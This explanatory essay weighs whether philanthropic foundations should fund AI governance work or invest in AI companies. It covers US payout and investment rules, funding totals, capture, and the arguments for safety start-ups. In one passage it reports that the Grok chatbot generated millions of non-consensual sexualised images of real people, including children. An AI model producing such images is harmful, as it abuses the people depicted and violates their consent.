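# Should foundations fund AI governance or AI companies?

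## What foundations can fund in AI, and with what kinds of money

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company and spends most of its budget on grants to other organisations. Foundations have funded work on artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade, at first largely through university laboratories. Those that want AI to turn out well for the public can now fund AI governance work or back AI enterprises, and some do both. AI governance work is research, advocacy, training and independent testing meant to shape the rules and oversight for building and using AI. AI enterprises are organisations that build or sell AI products or services and get their money mainly from investment and revenue.

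Tax law partly determines what a foundation can fund in AI, because a foundation holds more than one kind of money and each has its own restrictions. US law matters most because the largest funders in the field are American.

### Endowment and payout

The IRS, the US tax authority, sorts charities into two classes. Public charities include churches, hospitals, universities and organisations that raise money from many sources. Private foundations typically have one major source, and most of them make grants instead of running programmes themselves. *Understanding the 5% Payout Rule* (Brown, McGerty and Teodosio, 2026) traces the main rule on foundations, a minimum on what they must spend, to that difference. Congress set the minimum because foundations could otherwise invest a donor's gift for ever and spend very little of it. It set none for public charities, which were already running active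 programmes.

A foundation's endowment is the donated money it invests. US foundations together hold more than $1.6 trillion, according to *Stop Treating Impact Investing as a Side Hustle* (2026), an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy by investors at the venture firm Kapor Capital. About 95% of that stays in endowments and about 5% goes to grantees. Usually the chief executive spends the 5% on the foundation's mission, while the chief investment officer tries to grow the other 95%. Most boards judge the investment officer almost entirely on returns.

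The 5% applies to the market value of everything a foundation owns, excluding what it uses directly for its charitable work and subtracting any debt it took on to buy the rest. The IRS calls the resulting amount the minimum investment return. A foundation with $1 billion in investments and no debt therefore has to pay out about $50 million a year, less some taxes, whether or not its investments made money. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that falls short owes 30% of the shortfall, then a further 100% if it has not made up the difference within 90 days of a notice. A foundation that pays out more than required can carry the excess forward for five years.

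Grants are the obvious way to meet the requirement, but *Private Foundation* (Chen and O'Rourke, 2026) also lists certain administrative costs, direct charitable activities, some asset purchases and program-related investments.

### Grants, program-related investments and mission-related investments

A grant is money given for a charitable purpose with no repayment expected. A foundation can make grants to companies as well as charities. According to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, a foundation that makes a grant to a company must exercise "expenditure responsibility", which in practice means checking and reporting how the company spends the money. Otherwise the foundation pays a tax on the grant.

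A program-related investment is a loan or share purchase that a foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose. The IRS applies three tests:

- The primary purpose is to accomplish one or more of the foundation's charitable purposes.
- Producing income or a gain in value is not a significant purpose.
- Influencing legislation or elections is not a purpose at all.

Most of the difficulty is in the second test. The IRS considers whether investors who care only about profit would be likely to make the same investment on the same terms. If they would, it is doubtful that the investment qualifies as charitable. Neither a high potential return nor an unexpected windfall rules an investment out, though. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Private Foundation* gives the example of a company developing a lifesaving drug for poor countries, when the drug would not otherwise be commercially viable. The AI equivalent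 might be a start-up making speech recognition for a language whose speakers have little to spend. A foundation would find it much harder to defend buying shares in a prominent AI company alongside ordinary venture capitalists at the same price.

Because of the test, program-related investments tend to involve a concession, which is the expected return a funder gives up by accepting worse terms than the market offers. In exchange, the investment counts towards the payout, though sometimes only temporarily. If the foundation with $1 billion lends a start-up $10 million, the loan covers $10 million of the $50 million it must distribute that year. When the start-up repays the loan, the foundation has to add $10 million to what it must distribute, under the formula in the IRS's *Tax on private foundation failure to distribute income*. The foundation therefore pays out the same money twice, which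 is much of the attraction. If it buys shares instead, it must add the proceeds when it sells them, but only up to the amount that originally counted towards the payout. It can keep any gain above that amount in its endowment.

A mission-related investment comes from the endowment. The foundation picks it to fit the mission but still seeks a financial return, and it does not count towards the 5% payout requirement, according to a law-firm article on JD Supra. For years the worry was that these investments could incur the tax on "jeopardizing" investments. The IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)* sets that tax at 10% of the amount a foundation invests in a way that endangers its charitable purposes, with an exception for program-related investments but not for mission-related ones. The IRS's *Investments Made for Charitable Purposes* (2015) covers mission-related investments without using the term.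 Under that notice, managers may accept a lower expected return because an investment furthers the mission, provided they exercise "ordinary business care and prudence". Regulators consider each investment in light of the whole portfolio, and one that was prudent when the managers made it does not become a violation because it later loses money.

That leaves foundations considerable room to invest in risky AI companies, at least in small amounts. Whether such investments lower returns is disputed. The Kapor investors call the expected sacrifice a myth, citing a review of more than 1,000 papers and their own fund's place in the top quarter for returns. But they are promoting the approach, and an average across all values-based investing is weak evidence about young AI firms.

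### Limits on ownership and lobbying

The rule on "excess business holdings" limits how much of a company a private foundation can own, with an initial tax of 10% of the value of any excess. The IRS traces the rule to Congress's concern in 1969 that rich families were keeping control of their businesses by moving the shares into a foundation. According to the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*, a foundation may generally own up to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its insiders own. If the founder and the foundation's managers hold 15%, the foundation can hold 5%. The combined limit rises to 35% when unrelated people have effective control of the company. A foundation with no more than 2% of the votes and 2% of the total value complies regardless of what its insiders own.

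The restriction on lobbying affects governance work most directly. A private foundation pays tax on money it spends trying to influence legislation. However, the IRS's *General support grants to public charities* allows it to give an unrestricted grant to a charity that lobbies, as long as the grant isn't earmarked for lobbying. The IRS's *Specific project grants* also allows it to fund a project that includes lobbying, up to the amount budgeted for everything else. If a charity plans a $500,000 project that includes $100,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000.

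Much policy work does not count as lobbying. Under the IRS's *Taxable expenditures*, a foundation can pay for public discussion of a broad social problem, even one that a legislature is considering, if the discussion does not address the merits of a specific bill. The IRS also exempts technical advice that a legislative committee has asked for. A foundation can therefore fund a report on how AI systems fail, but not a campaign for a named bill on AI testing, at least with its own money.

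The restrictions apply to the foundation, not the donor. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, are the largest donors in AI safety. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they had about $10 billion in a private foundation, about $11 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune, and more in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants. They have also funded lobbying. A donor with money in several places can use whichever has rules that suit the purpose, so a foundation's legal form may show only part of what its donor can do.

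### Governance work in practice

Foundations can fund meetings of scientists. For example, the Packard Foundation gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring leading researchers from different countries together to work on reducing AI risks (Packard Foundation, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*).

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder, supported antitrust suits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit.

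The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is offering a prize of $5–20 million to whoever can start inspections between leading AI companies. The inspections would be independently supervised and would look for security risks before a model's release. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of funders kept by the small grantmaking platform Manifund, gives the details.

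The people who do this work belong to two overlapping communities that don't fully agree. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff distinguish an AI ethics community, concerned with bias, transparency and power, from an AI safety community, concerned with catastrophic risks and more inclined to technical research. Both want measures such as independent auditing, but they often have different funders, which makes total spending hard to count.

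### Three kinds of AI enterprise

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They need a great deal of money. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and more than $100 million on its latest model as of early 2025. A foundation's investment is unlikely to decide whether such a company exists, but it might bring the foundation a financial return or some influence. Omidyar Network gave influence as its reason for taking a stake in Anthropic, saying that it wanted to help maintain ethical commitments.

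Some of these labs are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. This duty leaves a lot to the directors' judgement, so who appoints them matters more than the legal form. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in 2025 and gave its nonprofit parent a 26% stake worth around $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). At that valuation, the whole company is worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake would cost $10 billion. An outside foundation buying into a frontier lab will therefore rarely come near the ownership limits. The limits matter more when an endowment backs a small start-up.

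A nonprofit lab can also become a business after donors have funded it. Stella Biderman, who leads the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, told the Chronicle that big foundations ask how they can know the lab won't "pull an OpenAI". Biderman had turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million, more than 30 times the lab's annual budget, if the lab gave up its charitable status.

AI assurance companies sell products and services that test, audit, monitor or secure AI systems. Omidyar Network's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, has called for "seat belts and catalytic converters" for AI, including tools to detect deepfakes and systems for auditing models. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters in large numbers because governments set emission limits. If AI assurance is similar, the companies' sales will depend on the rules that governance work tries to bring about, and a foundation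 that funds only the companies may find they have few customers.

Foundations can also fund companies that bring AI to people whom markets serve badly. Leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English but more than 60% of the time in Yoruba, a major West African language, according to Gates Foundation figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). The users of such products often cannot pay as much as a commercial investor would want. Some of the best-known projects are not businesses. A partnership between the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation, for example, delivered AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million Indian farmers in 2025. According to the same article, less than 1% of AI investment is directed towards social impact, but the article does not define social impact, so the figure is only a rough indication.

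The case for foundation money differs by group. A frontier lab has plenty of investors, an assurance company may have investors but too few buyers, and a company serving poor customers may have many users but little revenue.

### How much money is on each side

AI companies raised $258.7 billion in venture capital in 2025, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. That was 61% of all venture capital worldwide, up from 30% in 2022. Deals above $100 million accounted for 73% of the value, and the five largest totaled nearly $63 billion, but the median deal was $5 million. A mid-sized foundation can matter a great deal in a round of that median size but hardly at all in the largest ones.

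Manifund has the best current estimate of philanthropic spending on AI safety and governance. Many of its figures, listed below, are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
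| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors whom it advises | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit's own funds | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | No figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $45m |
| Six smaller funders | Various | $32m | $93m |
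| Total | | about $566m | about $1,850m |

By these figures, venture capitalists invested about $460 in AI companies in 2025 for every dollar that philanthropists gave to AI safety and governance. About $109 billion of the venture money went to infrastructure and hosting firms. Without those firms, the ratio is about 260 to one, and for generative AI companies alone it is about 60 to one. But the OECD total leaves out what large public companies spend on AI internally, and including that spending would raise the ratio.

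The philanthropic total overstates funding for AI governance because it also includes technical research. It counts some money twice, where one funder gives through another, and Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including biological ones. But the table also omits foundations concerned mainly with rights, work and democracy, including the ten behind Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition. None of these corrections comes close to closing the gap.

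Philanthropic money will more than triple in a year if the 2026 expectations hold, and venture capital may be growing at a similar pace. AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Should Worry Everyone* reports about $297 billion of venture funding in the first quarter of 2026, 80% of it for AI. That would be nearly as much AI funding in three months as in all of 2025, although the figure is second-hand and probably not calculated by the OECD's method.

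The imbalance with venture capital is partly due to what foundations have chosen to fund, since they are not short of money in general. Five percent of $1.6 trillion is $80 billion a year, so the $566 million of 2025 equals about 0.7% of what US foundations would have to pay out for all purposes. A large gap does not by itself show that the next dollar does more good in governance. That depends on additionality, the share of a result that would not have happened without the funder's money.

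### Capture and accountability

Capture happens when a regulator, watchdog or funder starts to favour the interests of those it should check or those who pay for it. AI companies can gain this kind of influence over the people who are supposed to watch them. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes how many of the founders and investors who are speeding up the industry also pay for work on its consequences. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentary newsletter, gives the example of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices. SaferAI gets most of its funding from Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher has advised on its rating method. The newsletter acknowledges three downgrades, which are evidence against the idea that SaferAI is lenient, but objects that nobody requires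 such ties to be public. Some funders try to avoid the problem. Astralis, for example, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

It can also run from donors to public policy. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued that wealthy donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks was relying on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money, more than $1 billion in all, to a small circle of donors. Funding is indeed concentrated, with Coefficient alone accounting for 72% of the 2025 total in the table. But this shows only that donors had the opportunity to influence policy. Establishing capture would take further evidence, such as an official or a grantee who changed position to please them.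 The public could also distrust AI for reasons unrelated to donors.

Critics on the left make a related complaint about big philanthropy in general. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest donors as "accountable to almost no one" and calculates that taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of each dollar an ultra-wealthy American gives. If that is right, the public pays for much of this giving but has no vote on it.

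Accountability is easier to judge by asking who can remove, sue, outvote or publicly question the decision-maker. A foundation's board has no shareholders or electorate, and often chooses its own successors. The tax authority can penalise it and a state attorney general can take it to court, but grantees seldom criticise their funders. A company's directors answer to shareholders, though a foundation with a small stake will lose any vote the other shareholders care about. OpenAI has had to answer to several of these parties at once. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that regulators negotiated an agreement leaving OpenAI's nonprofit board in charge of the business, and that Elon Musk, an early donor, sued over what he called a betrayal of the mission. Outsiders can read the nonprofit's tax filings, but the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf warned that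 the forms are poorly suited to showing whether OpenAI's products serve its charitable purpose.

A foundation deciding between governance work and AI enterprises, or looking back on a choice it has already made, needs answers to four questions:

1. What did the money buy?
2. Would it have happened anyway?
3. What influence did the funder gain or give up?
4. Who could hold the funder and the recipient to account?

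## The argument for funding AI companies instead of governance work

Most organisations that work on AI safety are nonprofits funded by donations. In 2026 several writers in the field argued that more of them should be companies. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* is one of the fullest statements of this argument, and the post *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* collects arguments on both sides. The writers mostly have in mind small companies that sell monitoring tools, security tests or research software, not frontier labs.

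Manifund advises founders to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. If someone can, founders should consider taking the money, and they should rely on donations only if nobody can. If that is right, foundations that fund governance work may often be backing the wrong kind of organisation. But this advice is for founders, who can have excellent reasons to start a company that a foundation has no reason to invest in because other investors would have funded it anyway. For a foundation's investment to be worthwhile, the company has to do more good than governance work would, and the foundation's money has to make a difference to the company.

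### Growth and the tax deduction

A charity can charge for its services, but it can't sell shares. A company can raise money from investors before it has any revenue, spend it on growth and then reinvest what customers pay. It can also give its staff shares, which helps it compete for engineers a charity couldn't afford. Manifund points to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. Both began as nonprofits and later spun off companies so they could grow.

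Investors also have far more money than donors. Supporters of safety companies cite Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that raised $180 million in one round, three times what Longview Philanthropy gave in all of 2025. But Flapping Airplanes is an AI research lab, so its success is little evidence that investors who readily fund new AI would pay as much for ways of checking it.

A member of Longview's staff raised a more general objection in a reply to Carol, the main author of Manifund's article. A few companies make most of the profits, and a few organisations probably do much of the good. Getting to the top on either measure usually takes single-minded effort, and the most profitable choices are rarely the ones that do the most good. A company that aims for both will therefore tend to be outstanding at one and mediocre at the other. A philanthropist has little reason to want a company that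 is mediocre at doing good, and one that is mediocre at making money might as well have been a charity. Manifund's side accepted that the biggest corporations are not obviously the most useful. The objection is weaker when customers pay for the thing that does the good, as when a lab buys a test that catches dangerous behaviour.

The most obvious cost of funding a company instead of a charity is losing the tax deduction. A donor who earns $100 and pays income tax at 37% can give the whole $100 to a charity and deduct it, or pay the tax and put $63 into a company. The charity gets about 59% more than the company would (100/63 ≈ 1.59), which is the figure Manifund gives.

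Against this, Manifund sets a 10% chance that the organisation grows tenfold because it is a company. If it otherwise stays at size 1, its expected size is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

If the company has a chance p of growing tenfold and otherwise stays at size 1, its expected size is 1 + 9p. It comes out ahead when that exceeds 1.59, which happens when p is above about 6.5%.

The growth is worth only about 20% more than the deduction (1.9 against 1.59), not "way more", as Manifund concludes. That advantage disappears if the company does a sixth less good per dollar than the charity would have done, or if it runs an extra 31% risk of failing outright. Either is plausible for a start-up. Nobody has measured the 10%, so the calculation shows what a founder would have to believe, not what usually happens.

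For a foundation, the 1.59 falls to 1, because its donor took the deduction when the money went in and the foundation has the same dollar to spend whether it makes a grant or buys shares. On Manifund's assumptions, any extra chance of growth then makes the company the better choice. A foundation that buys shares may also get its money back, which it never does with a grant. However, a grant counts towards the 5% payout requirement, while an ordinary endowment investment does not.

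The calculation also leaves out other investors. Venture capitalists look for companies with a real chance of growing tenfold, and if they would have funded the growth anyway, the foundation can't take credit for it.

### What revenue measures

Charities can go a long time without learning whether their work is useful. Manifund puts the gap between fundraising rounds at 3 to 12 months, and even then grantmakers judge the work by guessing what others will need. A company's customers can respond within days or seconds. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes Dave Orr's observation that nonprofits can easily do things that "sound good to funders" without affecting the real world. It also cites BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, as saying that people buy a product only if they want it. Supporters add that a company's failure is visible because it runs out of money, while unused research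 can continue for years.

A lot of grant-funded work can fairly be criticised for being slow to find out whether anyone will use it. A test for dangerous behaviour achieves nothing if no lab adopts it, and an organisation that has to sell its tests will learn sooner whether labs want them.

But customers can report only on what they notice. The same post quotes Kat Woods on the other side, who argues that for-profits "massively distort" incentives because customers want their own lives to be better right away. The buyer of a monitoring tool can tell whether it stops embarrassing outputs, but can't easily tell whether it makes a catastrophe less likely, because catastrophes are rare and the worst ones have not happened. Manifund concedes that making money does not prove a company is providing value, and lists several ways to profit while doing harm, including selling addictive products, harming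 third parties and bending regulation.

The need for feedback is also a better argument for charging customers than for having shareholders. Manifund is itself a nonprofit and covers most of its costs with a 5% fee on donations made through its platform. If donors and grantees stop finding the platform useful, Manifund loses that income. A foundation that wants a grantee to get this kind of feedback could fund a charity that sells something.

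Another difficulty is that companies pay for only part of the harm they do. Suppose a fault in an AI product would do $10 million of damage but cost its maker only $1 million in lawsuits and lost customers. A tool that prevents the fault for $2 million would save society $8 million, but the maker has no financial reason to buy it. Supporters of safety companies generally accept this, and some say outright that markets price safety badly.

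*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* argues that companies seldom act on ethics but do respond to lawsuits, fines and nervous investors, so safety can become a business once unsafe products cost companies enough. Its model is cybersecurity, where costly breaches created a market for firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The comparison is only partly apt. A company that suffers a breach loses its own data and working time, so it has its own reasons to pay for protection. Many of the people whom AI harms are neither its makers nor its customers, so the companies involved have less reason to pay to protect them.

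The post's main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025 Grok began producing sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. In nine days it made more than 4.4 million images, 1.8 million of them sexualised depictions of women. After California's attorney general opened an investigation, xAI introduced technical measures and limited image generation to paying subscribers. Critics complained that the company was now making money from the abuse. The post also reports that Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, announced new safety features only after families sued over young people's suicides.

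In both cases, the pressure came from public officials or the courts. The post acknowledges this and predicts that AI policy will speed up the growth of a safety market. Its evidence therefore supports funding governance work at least as much as investing in companies.

Legal pressure also affects what companies buy. A company facing a regulator or a lawsuit wants to show, at the lowest price, that it has done what the law requires. If a weak test satisfies the regulator, the company has little reason to pay for a strong one, and the seller of the weak test may win the contract. Sellers would then earn revenue for helping companies comply, whether or not their tests improved safety. Someone has to write a demanding standard and check that the tests meet it, and an assurance company that sells to the labs is badly placed to do either.

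### Who decides where the money goes

A few trusted grantmakers have decided most funding for AI safety. Manifund expects the money to grow a hundredfold and doubts that the number of grantmakers can keep up. Investors could relieve the shortage, because companies grow or shrink depending on how well they please customers, without a foundation having to judge each one. Relying on a few donors is also risky. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* cites the FTX Future Fund, which granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months before it collapsed in 2022. So much of the field's money now comes from Coefficient Giving that the field could still be badly damaged if that one funder changed its mind.

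The Longview employee who replied to Carol drew the opposite conclusion from the same growth. If much more charitable money is coming, grants should become larger and faster, and this may be the easiest time in history to start an ambitious nonprofit. By the employee's rough estimate, venture capital firms invest about $4–8 million a year per employee, and Coefficient gives away about $5.9 million per employee. If that is right, investors are no more efficient than Coefficient but employ far more people, and a philanthropic funder could hire more people too.

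Carol doubted that money was the main constraint. Funders may hold back because they fear paying for something harmful or flooding the field with poor work, and a bigger budget doesn't remove that fear. Carol's colleague complained of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to go first, so a decision can take weeks or months. Investors more often compete to get into a promising funding round.

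Investors' speed is a real advantage, but they are fast partly because their decision is easier. A venture capitalist has to estimate profit and can lose no more than the amount invested, while a philanthropist has to estimate the effects on everyone, including the chance that a project makes things worse. Manifund admits that a company without revenue still depends on trust, only from investors instead of grantmakers, and that the better source of funding depends on the project.

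### Products, papers and rules

A product can go straight into use, while a policy paper has an effect only if somebody with power reads it and acts on it. Supporters compare AI with card payments, where several firms handle each purchase and any of them can check for fraud. A request to an AI system may similarly pass through a filter, a service that picks a model and a monitoring tool before the model's maker applies its own checks. A company could sell a safeguard at each stage, and managers can approve the purchase even if they don't follow the research.

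The argument works best for harm that arises when businesses use AI. It is weaker for risks inside a frontier lab, where a dangerous model may exist for months before anyone outside can use it. A start-up can monitor such a model only if the lab gives it access. Policy researchers have no more access than the start-up, but the rules they work on can require a lab to let outsiders examine its models.

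Safeguards can also speed up the development and use of AI. Some critics of safety companies think AI's unreliability is holding back its most dangerous uses, such as mass surveillance. If a filter removes the mistakes customers notice, more customers will use AI for more things, and labs may feel able to move faster. Supporters reply that labs are racing for money and national advantage and would do so without safety tools. There is little evidence either way. A foundation still has to weigh the extra AI use a product causes against the harm it prevents.

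Governments can more easily require safety measures that companies already sell. A legislator is unlikely to require every powerful model to undergo a test no one knows how to run. This is probably the strongest reason for a foundation concerned with governance to fund a company, because the company would make governance work more useful.

Companies also depend on regulation, as they did with catalytic converters. A government can set a limit and let companies work out how to meet it, which creates customers for products that help. Supporters also cite Volvo, which let competitors use its patent on the three-point seat belt for free. But by their own account, Volvo gave up market share by doing so. It put safety ahead of profit, so the example doesn't show that safety can be made profitable.

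A foundation could therefore fund both a prototype and the rule that would require it. How much it should spend on each depends on what is missing. Money for developing a test would help most if regulators are ready to act but have no test to require. If good tests already exist but nobody has to use them, another testing company will struggle.

### Later giving and mission drift

Profits can pay for future philanthropy. Manifund notes that AI safety has its current funding because people like Dustin Moskovitz founded companies, and that the next wave of donations is likely to come from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. People who found safety companies today might become donors in the 2030s.

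These examples are all successes, however. To estimate how much a new company will add to future giving, a foundation would have to include founders who never get rich and those who get rich but keep the money. A foundation could increase its own future giving more simply by investing its endowment wherever returns are best and giving away the proceeds. Funding a safety company would increase future giving more only if the company earns more than other investments or its founders are unusually likely to donate. Money that arrives in ten years may also be too late to influence rules that governments are writing now.

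Seeking profit can also change a company's purpose. Investors may want it to sell to richer customers or move into a more profitable line of business. Even supporters expect many start-ups with a safety purpose to drift towards making AI more capable. They argue that drift can be healthy if the original idea was bad, and that nonprofits get distracted too, by chasing prestigious publications and pleasing funders. Critics usually cite OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. Supporters point to Anthropic, which has argued for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, although they admit that it has clearly sped up the development of advanced AI.

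A company can drift without a dramatic betrayal, through a series of small choices that are each reasonable at the time but together leave it in a position its founders never intended and can't easily get out of. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes a comment by Marius Hobbhahn, the co-founder of Apollo Research, warning that "it's very easy to rationalize all of these decisions in the moment".

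Manifund recommends looking for investors who share the mission, and considering whether to have investors at all. It says that being a public benefit corporation gives a company some protection against investor pressure but is "definitely not sufficient", because the law does little to make directors put the public benefit first. A foundation worried about the company drifting from its mission would need rights such as a board seat or a veto over changes to the company's purpose, which it may not get with a small stake.

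### Work with no suitable customer

Manifund excludes some kinds of work from its argument, though it says it would still like to see ways of turning them into companies. Published basic research benefits everyone, so nobody has much reason to pay for it alone. Advocacy has no revenue that tracks whether it is doing good. Some of those an organisation wants to help, such as animals, can't pay. A watchdog for AI labs probably shouldn't take money from them.

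A large part of AI governance work has no paying customer, including policy research, public advocacy and independent scrutiny of the labs. Training is a partial exception, since students or employers could pay for courses. A company can sell tests to a lab that wants to improve its model, but the public also needs someone to test models that labs would rather leave untested. That testing needs a grant, a government contract or a fee that labs are legally required to pay to a third party.

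Carol's colleague at Manifund suggested a way to narrow the gap. Large philanthropic funders could act as buyers, offering prizes or paying for good work after it is done. The model is an advance market commitment, in which a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet to give companies a reason to develop it. New organisations would then usually be companies, and investors would pay their early costs in the hope of selling to the philanthropists later.

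A foundation could use companies without owning them by promising to pay for results. For example, it could offer to pay for a reliable method of detecting a specific kind of deception in AI models, and pay nothing if no one succeeded. But somebody at the foundation would still have to decide whether a result was good enough, so it would still need skilled grantmakers, who are in short supply. The terms would also be hard to write for policy work, where success may mean that a government dropped a bad idea.

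### When an investment beats a grant

Even when a company has customers, a foundation still needs to know whether its money would add anything. *When Can Impact Investing Create Real Impact?* (Brest and Born, 2013) sets out the standard way to think about this. Impact investing means putting money into companies to do good as well as earn a return. A longer version of the article, *Unpacking the Impact in Impact Investing*, published by Stanford Social Innovation Review, separates the good a company does from the good an investor does by funding it. The investor has an impact only if the company does more, or does it better, than it would have without the investment.

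Supporters of safety companies often argue only about the company's impact, not about its investors' impact. They point out that online payments had existed since the 1990s when Stripe was founded in 2010 to make them easy for programmers, so a profitable gap can go unfilled for years. If so, a talented founder can make a large difference, but the founder's investors may not, since another investor might have written the same cheque.

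A simple test puts the foundation's choice into numbers. Let:

- a be the share of the investment that is truly extra, meaning that the company would not have raised it elsewhere
- e be the social value of each extra dollar
- c be the concession per dollar invested
- g be the social value of each dollar it could have granted instead.

A grant costs its full amount, while an investment costs only the concession, because the foundation expects to get the rest back. Each dollar invested produces a × e of social value at a cost of c. Investing beats granting when:

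a × e / c > g

Suppose a foundation invests $10 million in an assurance company on terms that give up 40 cents on the dollar, so the investment really costs $4 million. Suppose also that each extra dollar, meaning one the company would not otherwise have raised, does $1.20 of good, and each dollar of grants does $1 of good. If half the investment is extra, it does $6 million of good, 1.5 times as much as $4 million in grants. If only a fifth is extra, it does $2.4 million of good, 0.6 times as much as the grants. The two options do equal good when a third of the investment is extra.

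A foundation that works on AI governance may have grants available that are worth more than they cost. Suppose a policy project has a 1-in-50 chance of securing a rule worth 100 times the project's cost. Its expected value is twice its cost (g = 2), so the grant is better than even the investment with a ratio of 1.5. Two-thirds of the capital would have to be extra for the investment to match the grant. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, but a foundation that assumes g = 1 for all governance work has largely decided the comparison in advance.

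e can also be negative. If a company mostly speeds up a dangerous technology, each extra dollar does harm, and the investment does the most harm when the foundation's money makes the most difference.

Delay can also make a program-related investment do less good than a grant. The investment counts towards the payout, so it can take the place of grants this year, which the foundation then makes only when the money returns. In the first example, where half the capital is extra, each dollar invested does 60 cents of good now and returns 60 cents after allowing for the concession. If grants do only half as much good by then, the returned money will do 30 cents of good. The total is 90 cents of good, compared with a dollar from an immediate grant. A mission-related investment avoids this problem because it replaces another investment in the endowment, not a grant.

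### Market-rate deals and extra capital

The test is hard to apply to investments that cost the foundation almost nothing. When c is close to zero, almost any extra capital makes the ratio very large, so a foundation that gave up 1 cent on the dollar would beat a grant even if only 1% of its money were extra. But ordinary investors are happy to invest on market terms, so a tends to fall as c does. To know whether its investment beat a grant, the foundation would have to estimate a to within about a percentage point, which no one can do for a start-up.

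Brest and Born see no such difficulty with concessions. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they describe the lost return as "in effect, a charitable donation or grant". They argue that a concession adds capital almost by definition, provided the company can use it, because no ordinary investor would offer the same terms. A later article in the same publication says explicitly that an impact investment has to lower the company's cost of capital below what commercial markets charge. Even then, not all the money is necessarily extra. A company that could have raised $10 million from ordinary investors may take the foundation's $10 million because it is cheaper, and may save some money without building anything more.

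Besides accepting a low return, a foundation can make a concession by guaranteeing a loan, waiting longer for its money or agreeing to take losses before other investors do. In 2012 Bloomberg Philanthropies used a grant to reduce Goldman Sachs's risk on a $9.6 million investment in a programme to stop young people leaving New York's Rikers Island jail from reoffending. If an arrangement like that attracts investment that would not otherwise have been made, each philanthropic dollar brings in more than one extra dollar and a rises above 1. This is the best case for investing, but it requires the foundation to know that the other investors would have refused without its help, and they have a strong incentive to say so even if it is false.

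Brest and Born think market-rate investors can also add capital where markets work badly. Ordinary investors may not know about a company in a poor country, or may find a deal too small to be worth the cost of investigating. They may also wrongly assume that a company with a social purpose can't make money. An investor with special knowledge could then earn a normal return and still do good. But Brest and Born suspect that some of these deals involve a hidden concession, because the investor takes on extra risk or pays for expensive research that ordinary investors would not have funded.

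They think an investor who buys shares on a stock exchange adds nothing, because the buyer usually pays another shareholder and the company receives no money. Buying shares in a private company from an early employee has the same problem, although it might encourage people to join start-ups by making it easier to cash out later.

*The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital* (Green and Roth, 2025) models what happens when investors compete to own companies that do good. In the model, some strategies produce both more impact and higher returns than the most common approaches to social investing. The usual approach can go wrong when a useful company is already profitable enough to attract ordinary investors, because a foundation that outbids them changes who owns the company but not what it does. The foundation's money would do more at a company that is not quite profitable enough to attract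 them.

They also find that a company can sometimes have more impact by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value, because a more profitable company can attract investors who don't care about its purpose. For AI assurance, this is also a reason to fund governance work. A rule requiring independent testing would raise every testing company's revenue, and ordinary investors could then provide the capital.

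AI attracts most of the world's venture capital, so it is not an overlooked market in general. Brest and Born give the example of an environmentally minded investor who gets into a clean-technology fund that would have filled up anyway. A foundation that joins a popular AI funding round is in the same position. Overlooked opportunities are more plausible among safety companies whose customers will appear only after new rules, or products for people with little money. One would have to check specialist funds' records to see whether they have found such opportunities.

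### Evidence from impact investing

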